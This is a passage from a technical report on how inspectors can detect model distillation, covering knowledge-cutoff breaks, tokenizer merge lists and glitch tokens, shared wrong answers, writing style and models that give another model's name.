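The loss is lowest when $q(a) = \lambda d(a) + (1-\lambda)p(a)$, where $d(a)$ is how often token $a$ comes next in the real text. If the newer text always names the new manager, a perfectly trained student would give these probabilities:

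| Student's training | New manager | Old manager | Expected breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by the teacher | 5% | 60% | December 2024 or earlier |
| Soft labels only, on newer text | 5% | 60% | December 2024 |
| Soft labels, with 10% weight on the text itself | 14.5% | 54% | December 2024, perhaps a faint one in December 2025 |
| Soft labels, with 50% weight on the text itself | 52.5% | 30% | December 2024 and December 2025 |

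In this example, the new manager becomes the student's most probable answer once $\lambda$ exceeds about 35%. The student's knowledge would then have two breaks, since it would be weaker for 2025 than for 2024 and absent for 2026. At a lower $\lambda$, the newer facts could show up in the student's probabilities but not in most of its answers, so a question-based test might miss them.

The grammar test should also give the teacher's date in the first two cases, because the student copies the teacher's choice of verbs.

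### The closest experiments

Some researchers train a model only on historical text, then use a modern model to help teach it to hold a conversation. The teacher's knowledge is much newer than the student's, so any modern facts the student has learned may have come from the teacher.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They then trained it further with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers, and finally fine-tuned it on conversations between the model and Claude Opus 4.6. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this model, their own TypewriterLM and others on 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that was not in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

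| Model | Source of post-training | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, cutoff 1930 | None | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, cutoff 1930 | Feedback from and conversations with Claude | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, cutoff 1900 | Answers written by a modern model | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, cutoff 1913 | None | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, cutoff 1913 | Answers built from old documents | 20.3% | 0.6% |

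Talkie's increase from 0.3% to 0.9% amounts to about six events. Post-training also made the model six times as likely to answer correctly about events before its cutoff, so it may just have become better at expressing modern facts it had already picked up in pretraining. Levine and colleagues attribute Talkie's knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency to imperfect filtering of the pretraining text. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to periodicals that a library had dated by their first year of publication.

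The modern teacher had a clearer effect on style, since an early version of Talkie answered in lists after this training. Other developers try to prevent leaks from post-training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that rejects training conversations that require knowledge from after 1999.

These results suggest that a student does not pick up its teacher's knowledge cutoff from a little teaching on everyday tasks. They do not contradict the first case above, where the student learns everything it knows from the teacher.

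*TiC-LM* (2025) comes closer to the third case. It updated a 3-billion-parameter model month by month on web pages from 2013 to 2024. One version added a penalty when the model's predictions differed from those of the previous month's model. This version learned each new month as well as the version without the penalty, which fits the prediction that the date moves forward. But the two versions also forgot older months equally, so the penalty may have been too weak to matter. Each model also started from the previous one's weights and was only a month ahead of it.

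### Dates that models state

Asking a model for its cutoff is the easiest test and the least reliable. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small model after shifting every year in the data by a fixed amount. When asked for the current year, the copies answered within one year of the shifted date in all eight trials, even when that date was 2223. The date from the grammar test matched the shifted date in only one trial. A short line in a model's instructions can also change the year it states.

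A student trained on its teacher's conversations may repeat the teacher's stated cutoff, but the same date could also come from other training text. Pęzik and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 all give September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 Turbo. ChatGPT conversations posted online are one possible source. A stated cutoff is therefore about as weak a clue to a model's teacher as the model's claim to be another company's product.

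Models also report their own knowledge inaccurately. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know the answer to only 38%.

### How much an early date proves

Ordinary models often have a gap between their reported and effective cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues list developer-reported cutoffs for 23 models. The last measured break came a median of three months before the reported date, at least six months before it for more than a third of the models, and at most 17 months before it. Re-distilling a year-old model would produce a gap within this range.

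A pair of breaks is not much better evidence. Gemma 3 27B has two, and Google pretrained it by distillation, so it seems to fit the third case. But at least 13 of the models, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023, and all nine developers are unlikely to have used teachers with the same cutoff. The break more likely comes from the questions themselves or from web sources that all the developers used.

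Old training data can make the estimated date earlier than the cutoff the developer chose. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on Chinese books from before 1840, but its knowledge faded gradually from around 1820, when the court chronicles in its data end. When Liu added later court records to a smaller model's training data, that model's predictions improved for the years the records covered.

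Another possible explanation is that the developer expects the model to look up recent events online, and so has less reason to train it on new text. Several teachers with different cutoffs could leave several breaks, or the newest teacher could obscure the others' cutoffs. Model size also matters. Google gives the same cutoff for the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, but the smaller one's measured break came four months earlier.

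An inspector with access to the declared training data could rule out some of these explanations by training a small model on it in the ordinary way. Liu trained three such models, each in about four hours on one chip. Cheng and colleagues found that small and large models trained on the same data had the same effective cutoff for Wikipedia. If the small model's knowledge extended a year later than the suspect model's, old data would no longer explain the gap. Finding a break in a suspected teacher's knowledge at the same month as the suspect model's would strengthen the case, although two models trained on the same web crawls could also share a break. The tokenizer may provide separate evidence of the age of the text it was trained on.

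A model's knowledge of events after a training freeze is stronger evidence that the freeze was broken than its ignorance of them is that the freeze was kept. If a model without internet access can reliably answer questions about those events, and the answers could not have been predicted, someone must have trained it after the events happened. If it cannot, its developer may still have trained it after the freeze on outputs from a teacher trained before it.

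## What a reused tokenizer reveals about origin and data

A student can start from random weights and still use its teacher's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer from a large sample of text before they train the model, and store it in a file separate from the weights. An inspector can use this file to estimate which languages and kinds of text the sample contained. But many developers reuse published tokenizers, so finding the same one in two models is weak evidence that one taught the other.

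### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The software splits a sample of text into words and each word into bytes, which for English are single letters. It then counts every pair of neighboring tokens and joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, often between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. The merge list records these merges in order.

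Suppose a tiny sample contains "the" five times, "he" twice, "then" twice and "hen" once:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Next most frequent pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e (10 times) | t + h (7 times) | he |
| 2 | t + he (7 times) | he + n (3 times) | the |
| 3 | the + n (2 times) | he + n (once) | then |

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the same order. With these three merges, "then" becomes a single token and "hens" becomes "he", "n" and "s".

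A different sample would usually produce a different list of merges. For example, the 52nd merge in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is rare in ordinary prose but very common in computer code, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

### From merge order to data shares

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned this reasoning into a general method, based on the fact that each merge was the most frequent pair at that step.

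As a simple case, suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English and code, and let $\alpha$ be the English share. One pair of letters occurs 30 times per thousand tokens in English and 5 times in code. Another occurs once in English and 20 times in code. If the software merged the first pair first, that pair must have been at least as frequent in the whole sample:

$$30\alpha + 5(1-\alpha) \ge 1\alpha + 20(1-\alpha).$$

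This gives $\alpha \ge 15/44$, so English made up at least 34% of the sample. The next merge can set an upper limit. Suppose the software then merged the second pair ahead of a third, which occurs 12 times in English and twice in code. Then $\alpha + 20(1-\alpha) \ge 12\alpha + 2(1-\alpha)$, so English made up at most 62%.

With $n$ categories of text, the condition at step $t$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m} \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p,$$

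where $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$, $m$ is the pair that the software merged, and $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in category $i$ after the earlier merges. An inspector does not have the original sample and has to count pairs in similar text, so the conditions may contradict each other slightly. Hayase and colleagues therefore let each condition fail by some amount and look for the shares that make the total failure as small as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. For a commercial tokenizer, solving it can take up to a day.

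They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The table shows the typical error in each category's share, calculated from their results for mixtures of five categories.

| Categories | Random guessing | Best simpler method | Merge order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 20 points | 9 points | 0.02 points |
| Programming languages | 20 points | 5 points | 0.06 points |
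| Sources of English text, such as books and Wikipedia | 20 points | 14 points | 1.3 points |

The simpler methods measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category, or count how many of its tokens are typical of each one. Sources of English text are harder to separate because they share most of their words.

An inspector should expect larger errors than these in practice, because the researchers counted pairs in text from the same collections they used to build the tokenizers. When they built tokenizers from web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. Estimates with that error are still accurate enough to distinguish a mostly English sample from a multilingual one.

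The results for commercial tokenizers agree with much of what their developers have published. Hayase and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's sample was 99% English, and OpenAI had filtered its data to keep only English. Hayase and colleagues also estimate that code made up 63% of the sample for GPT-3.5 and 58% for an early Claude tokenizer, and that 39% of GPT-4o's sample was in languages other than English. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's. Meta added another 27,744, and they estimate that 48% of the text behind those was in languages other than English.

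### Whether the sample contained a particular dataset

Later studies test whether a developer used one particular dataset, such as the pages of a single website. Rare tokens are much more informative for this than merge order, because one website hardly changes the ranking of common pairs. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, found that a test based on merge order did no better than chance.

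Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times in the sample to enter the vocabulary. A common word will pass this threshold with or without any one website. But if a username occurs 900 times on one website and 300 times everywhere else, it can enter only if the sample included that website. Tong and colleagues give the real example of "davidjl", a token in OpenAI's tokenizers that comes from a Reddit user's data.

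They trained tokenizers on half of a set of 4,133 websites and tried to work out which half. Their best test compares the target with 96 shadow tokenizers, which an auditor trains with and without the website in question. It had an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. AUC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen included website above a randomly chosen excluded one, so guessing gives 0.5. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised the AUC to 0.875 with at most 20 shadow tokenizers by measuring how much of a website's text consists of rare tokens. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the excluded websites, their test found 37% of the included ones.

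Both studies assume that the auditor can collect similar data and knows how the developer trained the tokenizer. The researchers could check their results because they had built the target tokenizers themselves, but nobody outside a company can check a result for its commercial tokenizer. If the model is a distilled student with a reused tokenizer, a positive result would indicate that the website was in the sample used to train the tokenizer, but the student may never have trained on it.

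### Odd vocabulary entries

Some vocabulary entries are unusual enough to identify a tokenizer. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the roughly 1,660 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have more than two Chinese characters. An expert panel classified 773 of them (46.6%) as spam or junk, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. GPT-4's vocabulary contained no such tokens.

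OpenAI kept the GPT-4o vocabulary for later models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The later models that Zhang and colleagues tested have trouble with the same junk tokens. When asked to repeat a token, GPT-4.1 succeeded 97% of the time with ordinary Chinese tokens but only 52% with the junk ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary, repeated all of them correctly.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes such "glitch tokens" to a mismatch between the tokenizer's sample and the model's training data. A string can be common enough in the sample to become a token but so rare in the training data that the model never learns a useful embedding for it, which is the list of weights that represents the token inside the model. Zhang and colleagues think the junk tokens do appear in GPT-4o's pretraining data but not in its later training.

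An inspector with access to the weights can look for unusually small embeddings, which often belong to tokens the model rarely or never saw. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* finds about 936 such embeddings among the roughly 200,000 tokens of gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with public weights. It also uses the gpt-oss embeddings to find a glitch token for GPT-5, whose weights are secret. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word, GPT-5 answered with the Malayalam word for "people". An inspector who can only send prompts could therefore test for a suspected tokenizer by asking the model to repeat strings known to cause errors.

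A freshly initialized student with a reused tokenizer may have more glitch tokens than its teacher. If the teacher cannot reproduce a token, it will rarely write it, so a student trained only on the teacher's text will have little chance to learn it. The student will also miss tokens for subjects and languages that the developer's prompts did not cover. Many untrained tokens for Thai or Hindi would suggest that the tokenizer came from a more multilingual project than the student did, but an ordinary English model trained with a reused public tokenizer would show the same pattern. These predictions follow from how the training works, but none of the studies described here tested them.

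Odd entries can also help date a tokenizer and its model. If a token names something that first appeared in 2024, the developer must have built the tokenizer in 2024 or later, and the model is at least as recent. But the model and its effective cutoff may be much later than the tokenizer, because developers can reuse old tokenizers. OpenAI introduced the GPT-4o vocabulary in May 2024 and was still using it for GPT-5 in August 2025.

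Entries near the end of the merge list are the most likely to point to a specific source. *From Where Words Come* (2026) shows that in tokenizers trained on code, later merges occur in fewer software projects. A token's position also roughly indicates how common it was. Zhang and colleagues used this relationship to estimate that pages connected with one adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They tested the method on public datasets but could not check this figure against OpenAI's data.

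### When the student needs the teacher's tokenizer

Ordinary soft-label distillation compares the teacher's probability for each token with the student's, so the two models need the same vocabulary. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer treats the number 201 as one token, while Qwen3's splits it into 2, 0 and 1, so a Qwen3 teacher has no single probability for "201" that a Llama 3 student could copy. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* that two models could in theory have the same vocabulary and split text differently, but in practice models with the same vocabulary usually share the whole tokenizer.

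A student trained on hard labels can use any tokenizer, including one its developer trained from scratch, because that tokenizer can split the teacher's text in its own way.

Singh and colleagues also use soft labels with different tokenizers, by converting the teacher's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, only "Canberra" began with C, so the next byte has a 0.70 probability of being "C", however the student's tokenizer splits the word. The researchers give the student an extra output layer that predicts bytes, train it to match these probabilities, and remove the layer afterward.

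*X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) matches tokens instead. It first lines up stretches of the two token sequences that represent the same text. A table then links each student token to up to four teacher tokens. If both vocabularies contain the same string, the link is direct. Otherwise, the teacher's tokenizer splits the student's token, and the first piece gets most of the weight. For example, "201", split into digits, would be linked mainly to "2", with a tenth as much weight on "0" and a hundredth as much on "1".

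They compared several teachers for a Llama student with one billion parameters:

| Teacher | Same tokenizer as the student? | Teacher's average score | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary further training) | – | – | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 46.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 66.4% | 38.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 63.7% | 39.2% |

The teachers with different tokenizers produced slightly better students, but these teachers were also far stronger, so some of their advantage may have been lost in matching their tokens to the student's. Each training step took 27% or 50% longer than in standard distillation, depending on the version of the method. An older method could not match two- or three-digit numbers with the Qwen3 teacher, so its student solved only 2.6% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 15.5% for the student trained with X-Token.

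The students in both studies were already pretrained, so it is unclear how well these methods would work in a full-length run from random weights. Singh and colleagues say that distillation between different tokenizers is an open problem, and *CSD* (2026) says that mismatched tokenizers restrict the choice of teachers. A developer who wants soft labels therefore has a practical reason to keep the teacher's tokenizer. A new tokenizer makes ordinary soft-label distillation unlikely, but it is not evidence against training on text the teacher wrote.

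### How much a match proves

Two tokenizers are very unlikely to match by accident. Tong and colleagues compared the first 120,000 tokens of several commercial tokenizers. Even the most similar pair, from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, shared only 38.5% of the tokens that appeared in either. If two merge lists are identical over tens of thousands of steps, one developer almost certainly copied the other's file or both copied a third.

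But copying a tokenizer is common and often openly acknowledged. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-3 says that the model reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss* explains that its tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and OpenAI has published it for anyone to use. Hayase and colleagues list further cases:

| Original tokenizer | Also used by |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | GPT-4; Llama 3, with additions |
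| LLaMA (Meta) | Llama 2 |
| GPT-NeoX (an open model) | Pythia, OLMo and DCLM |

A matching tokenizer shows only that two models' developers used the same file, so it doesn't prove distillation. Llama 3's tokenizer matches GPT-3.5's, and OLMo's matches GPT-NeoX's, but neither match shows that the older model taught the newer one.

A match is even less informative when a company re-distills its own model. Suppose 95% of re-distilled students keep the old tokenizer, but so do 60% of the company's ordinary new models. A match would then multiply the odds of distillation by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A match with another company's unpublished tokenizer would be far more suspicious. Anthropic, for example, had not released Claude 3's tokenizer when Hayase and colleagues wrote. Even then, the match would show that someone had obtained the tokenizer, and an inspector would need other evidence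 that they had also trained on Claude's outputs.

Small additions to a tokenizer can help trace how it spread. Zhang and colleagues found six junk Chinese tokens in both Llama 3 and MiniCPM, a Chinese model family, with the same number in each category. GPT-3.5's vocabulary has none, so Llama 3's six presumably came from the merges Meta added. If MiniCPM has the same six, its developers probably took their tokenizer from Llama 3 rather than directly from OpenAI.

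The data behind a tokenizer may also differ from the data behind the model. Meta reported that about 82% of LLaMA's pretraining text came from two collections of web pages and 4.5% from books, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that its tokenizer was trained on 11% web pages and 23% books. They think Meta used a different mixture for the tokenizer, although Tong and colleagues list LLaMA among the models whose tokenizers were trained on the models' own pretraining data. The difference could be even larger for a re-distilled model, because its tokenizer may come from several models earlier. The tokenizer also contains no information about how much compute the teacher's training used.

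### When a release has no merge list

A developer can run a model without giving anyone its merge list. The list determines how to split a word when the vocabulary allows several ways, but other rules can determine this too. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) tested a rule that works from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits. In their example, the merge list splits "quantize" into "qu", "an" and "tize", and the new rule splits it into "quanti", "z" and "e".

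Sawada and Goyal applied this rule to Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B without retraining it. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 65.6% to 70.5%. Its translations from German became slightly worse, and its translations from Czech worsened more, dropping from 0.685 to 0.633 on a standard quality measure. They recommend the approach for protecting confidential data but acknowledge that it makes models harder to audit.

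The vocabulary alone still contains much of the evidence. Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the merge list if the tokens are numbered in the order the software created them. Even without that order, glitch tokens remain, and an inspector can still look for rare tokens with the test by Jain and colleagues, which does not use merge order.

If the developer says it built the tokenizer from the declared training data, an inspector could repeat the process. Standard BPE involves no random choices, so the same software, settings and text should produce the same merge list. Repeating it takes little compute compared with training a model. Hayase and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of text. A clearly different list would mean the tokenizer came from other text or settings, and the inspector could ask the developer which.

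## Errors, style and self-description copied from the teacher

A student picks up its teacher's mistakes and habits of phrasing along with its skills, and it may even give the teacher's name as its own. Inspectors can look for these traits by asking the model questions, without access to its weights. Close matches can show that two models are related, but they rarely show how. Models can also pick up these traits from web pages used in training, which contain common mistakes and a lot of text written by other companies' models.

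### Why a shared mistake is better evidence than a shared correct answer

Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence that one model taught another than shared correct answers are. Any good model will answer most questions correctly, whoever trained it, but there are many ways to be wrong.

The strength of a match is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the suspect model is a student of the candidate teacher, divided by the probability if the two are unrelated. Suppose that on a test with four options per question, a student would agree with the teacher on 92% of the questions the teacher gets right, and an unrelated model would agree on 90%. The ratio for a match on one of these questions is 0.92/0.90, or about 1.02.

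Suppose that on questions the teacher gets wrong, a student would choose the same wrong option half the time. An unrelated model that gets 30% of these questions wrong, choosing among the three wrong options at random, would match the teacher's mistake 10% of the time. A shared mistake is then 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as likely from a student as from an unrelated model, which is more evidence of distillation than 70 shared correct answers would give.

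However, unrelated models do not choose wrong options at random. Suppose the teacher got 20 questions wrong and the suspect gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them:

| How often two unrelated models that are both wrong choose the same option | Chance of matching one of the teacher's mistakes | Likelihood ratio for 10 matches out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (random choice) | 10% | 27,000 |
| 60% | 18% | 190 |
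| 87% | 26% | 13 |

The calculation treats the questions as independent, so it exaggerates the evidence if many of them depend on the same misunderstanding.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

The last two rows use figures from real models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, while random choice would give 13%. The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which attributes many of the shared errors to attractive wrong options.

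Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models err alike. In the four-option test, agreement rose by about 2 percentage points if the models came from the same company, and by about 13 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Inspectors therefore need a baseline from models as capable as the suspect, because weaker models would set it too low and make ordinary agreement look suspicious.

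Some models give the same wrong answers too often for a common misunderstanding to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had built on the other, matched on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Such a match suggests a very close relationship, but it could come from shared weights as easily as from distillation.

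Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for attractive wrong answers. They consider pairs of answers, one from each model, in which at least one is wrong. If $A$ is the share of these in which both models give the same wrong answer, and $E$ is the share expected by chance, the corrected score is

$$\kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}, \qquad E = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}\,h.$$

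Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' error rates, and $h$ is how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match. If both models are wrong 30% of the time and $h$ is 0.6, then $E$ is about 0.11. An observed share of 0.20 would give $\kappa \approx 0.11$.

They applied this to 38 models on ten benchmarks, and most of the agreement they found was above chance. They also measured how similarly the models write by testing how well their answers to open-ended prompts compressed together. The average $\kappa$ was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the least similar, so models that write alike also tend to make the same mistakes. The correction removes errors that most models make, but not errors that two developers introduced by using the same unusual data.

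Neither study measured how often a known student repeats its teacher's wrong answers, so the 50% in the example above is an assumption. An inspector would need to replace it with a rate measured in test students.

### Recognizing a model from its prose

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and held back 1,000 from each for testing. They did the same with four base models, which had only been pretrained. To find out what the classifiers relied on, they altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each version.

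| Text | Accuracy, five chatbots | Accuracy, four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarized | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Most answers can be traced to the model that wrote them by word choice alone. But the paraphrased and translated versions were also easy to recognize, so the models must differ in what they write about too.

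Students pick up their teacher's style from the text they are trained on. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A freshly initialized student has no earlier style to keep, so it should resemble its teacher at least as closely, but Sun and colleagues did not test one.

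By late 2026, chatbots could recognize some companies' models from their writing without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked which company's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight companies. It usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

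Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason. Unfamiliarity could also contribute, since they found that models are much better at naming human authors whose work they know well. A model that has read little of Kimi's text might choose a better-known name. This would explain the low accuracy, but it would not so easily explain why Kimi's text resembles Claude's and Qwen's resembles GPT's.

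Similar style also does not show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues left one model out of a classifier's training, then had it assign that model's answers to the remaining models. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. But it also assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on text from GPT-4o, so in that case it matched a teacher to its student. Release dates can often show which model was the teacher, but not if both learned from a third.

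Stock phrases are easier to check. Rawat and colleagues found numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the math answers they examined from Llama-3.3-70B, and "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They note that a customized prompt can keep such phrases out of the training text, so a student that lacks them may still have been trained on the teacher's answers.

### Unusual characters in o1 and o3 outputs

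Rawat and colleagues also found that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 unusually often use characters outside ASCII (the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols), such as round bullets and many mathematical signs. This mark appears to be an accident of training.

To test whether students inherit this habit, the researchers prepared two versions of each o1 answer. One kept the original characters, and the other replaced each unusual character with a six-character code. They then measured the loss of the suspect model, $\ell_S$, and of a reference model, $\ell_R$, on both versions:

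$$\Delta = (\ell_S-\ell_R)_{\text{codes}} - (\ell_S-\ell_R)_{\text{original}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the suspect model favors the original characters more than the reference model does. The researchers fine-tuned four small students on o1's answers and summarized reasoning for 1,000 questions, then tested them on 100 other math problems.

| Suspect model | Reference model | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
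| Four students of o1 | The same models before fine-tuning | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine Llama and Gemma models | Earlier models in the same families | -0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |

The four students are clearly separate from the nine models that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1. But those nine were ordinary releases, not students of another teacher, so the experiment does not rule out that fine-tuning on any text with many unusual characters could produce a similar gap.

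DeepSeek-R1's much higher value could mean that it learned a great deal from o1, or that the older DeepSeek model was a poor reference. The choice of reference matters, since GPT-OSS-120B's value more than doubled when the researchers replaced the smaller GPT-OSS model with GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Rawat and colleagues treat the characters as a clue alongside their main test, which compares candidate teachers.

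### Models that give another model's name

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation partly through models' mistakes about their own identity. They started with 50 prompts asking who made the model, where and with what technology. Software then repeatedly rewrote the prompts to get around the model's identity training, and GPT-4o mini compared the answers with a list of facts. The strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model.

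GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, and DeepSeek-V3 had a strict score of 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. About 32% of Qwen-Max's false claims involved Claude, while the related Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

The scores are a poor measure of distillation, as the researchers' comparison of base models with the finished chat models made from them shows:

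| Model | Strict score, base model | Strict score, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than chat models. But each chat model started from its base model's weights, so its training history includes all of the base model's training. The difference more likely arose because developers trained the chat models to give their correct names. The test also missed a known case of distillation, since Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft, alone or with OpenAI.

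In their second test, a model rates from 1 to 5 how similar two models' answers are in style, logic and content. Against one version of GPT-4o, an earlier version scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. These scores are also hard to interpret. On a set of math problems, six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored only 3.24 to 3.78 against R1, while Doubao, which the researchers consider one of the least distilled models, scored 4.13 against GPT-4o.

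Many models occasionally give the wrong name, even without special prompting. *Who do LLMs self identify as* (2026) asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, repeating each one five times. It excluded services that add hidden instructions, since those instructions might supply a name. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the typical model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers. An earlier survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name* (2026), found at least one such mistake in 36 of 102 models.

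How consistently a model gives the same wrong name may be more informative than how often it gives a wrong one. In the larger survey, 95 to 100% of the wrong names from three versions of Kimi K2 were Claude, which fits training on one teacher's conversations. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but it used more than a dozen names, none of which accounted for half of its mistakes. This suggests that it never learned a stable identity.

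### Similarities without deliberate distillation

Text on the web can also lead a model to consistently give the same wrong name for itself. A model that learns from posted ChatGPT conversations may call itself ChatGPT, just as it may repeat ChatGPT's stated cutoff. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that models claiming the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose chatbots are among the best known. In the survey of 190 models, Claude sometimes claimed to be Qwen or DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 did this only in Chinese, which fits the idea that it had learned what a Chinese-speaking chatbot usually calls itself. It also made the error more often on one company's servers than on others offering the same model.

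Two models may also share errors because their developers trained them on the same benchmark practice questions, some of which had wrong answers, or bought data from the same supplier.

Company records can help separate these causes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This makes distillation a more convincing explanation for why Moonshot's Kimi models resemble Claude in style and often use its name. But DeepSeek-V3 tends to call itself ChatGPT, so a model's stated name does not reliably identify every teacher it has had.

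Without such records, an inspector could train a shadow model on the declared web data, leaving out any text the developer had generated with the suspected teacher. If the shadow model made the same unusual mistakes as the suspected student, the web data could explain them. If only the suspected student made them, distillation would be more likely. The test would work best with obscure errors that appear in the teacher's answers but not in the declared data.

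Re-distillation within one company is harder to detect in this way. An ordinary successor would also be trained on much of the old model's data, and the company would probably train both to write in the same style. Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a text only 59.8% of the time. The name a model gives for itself doesn't help either, because teacher and student would both use the company's own model name. Even an old version number would be weak evidence, because *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that the latest Claude and OpenAI models it tested could correctly name their family but not their version.

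### How these traces fare under further training

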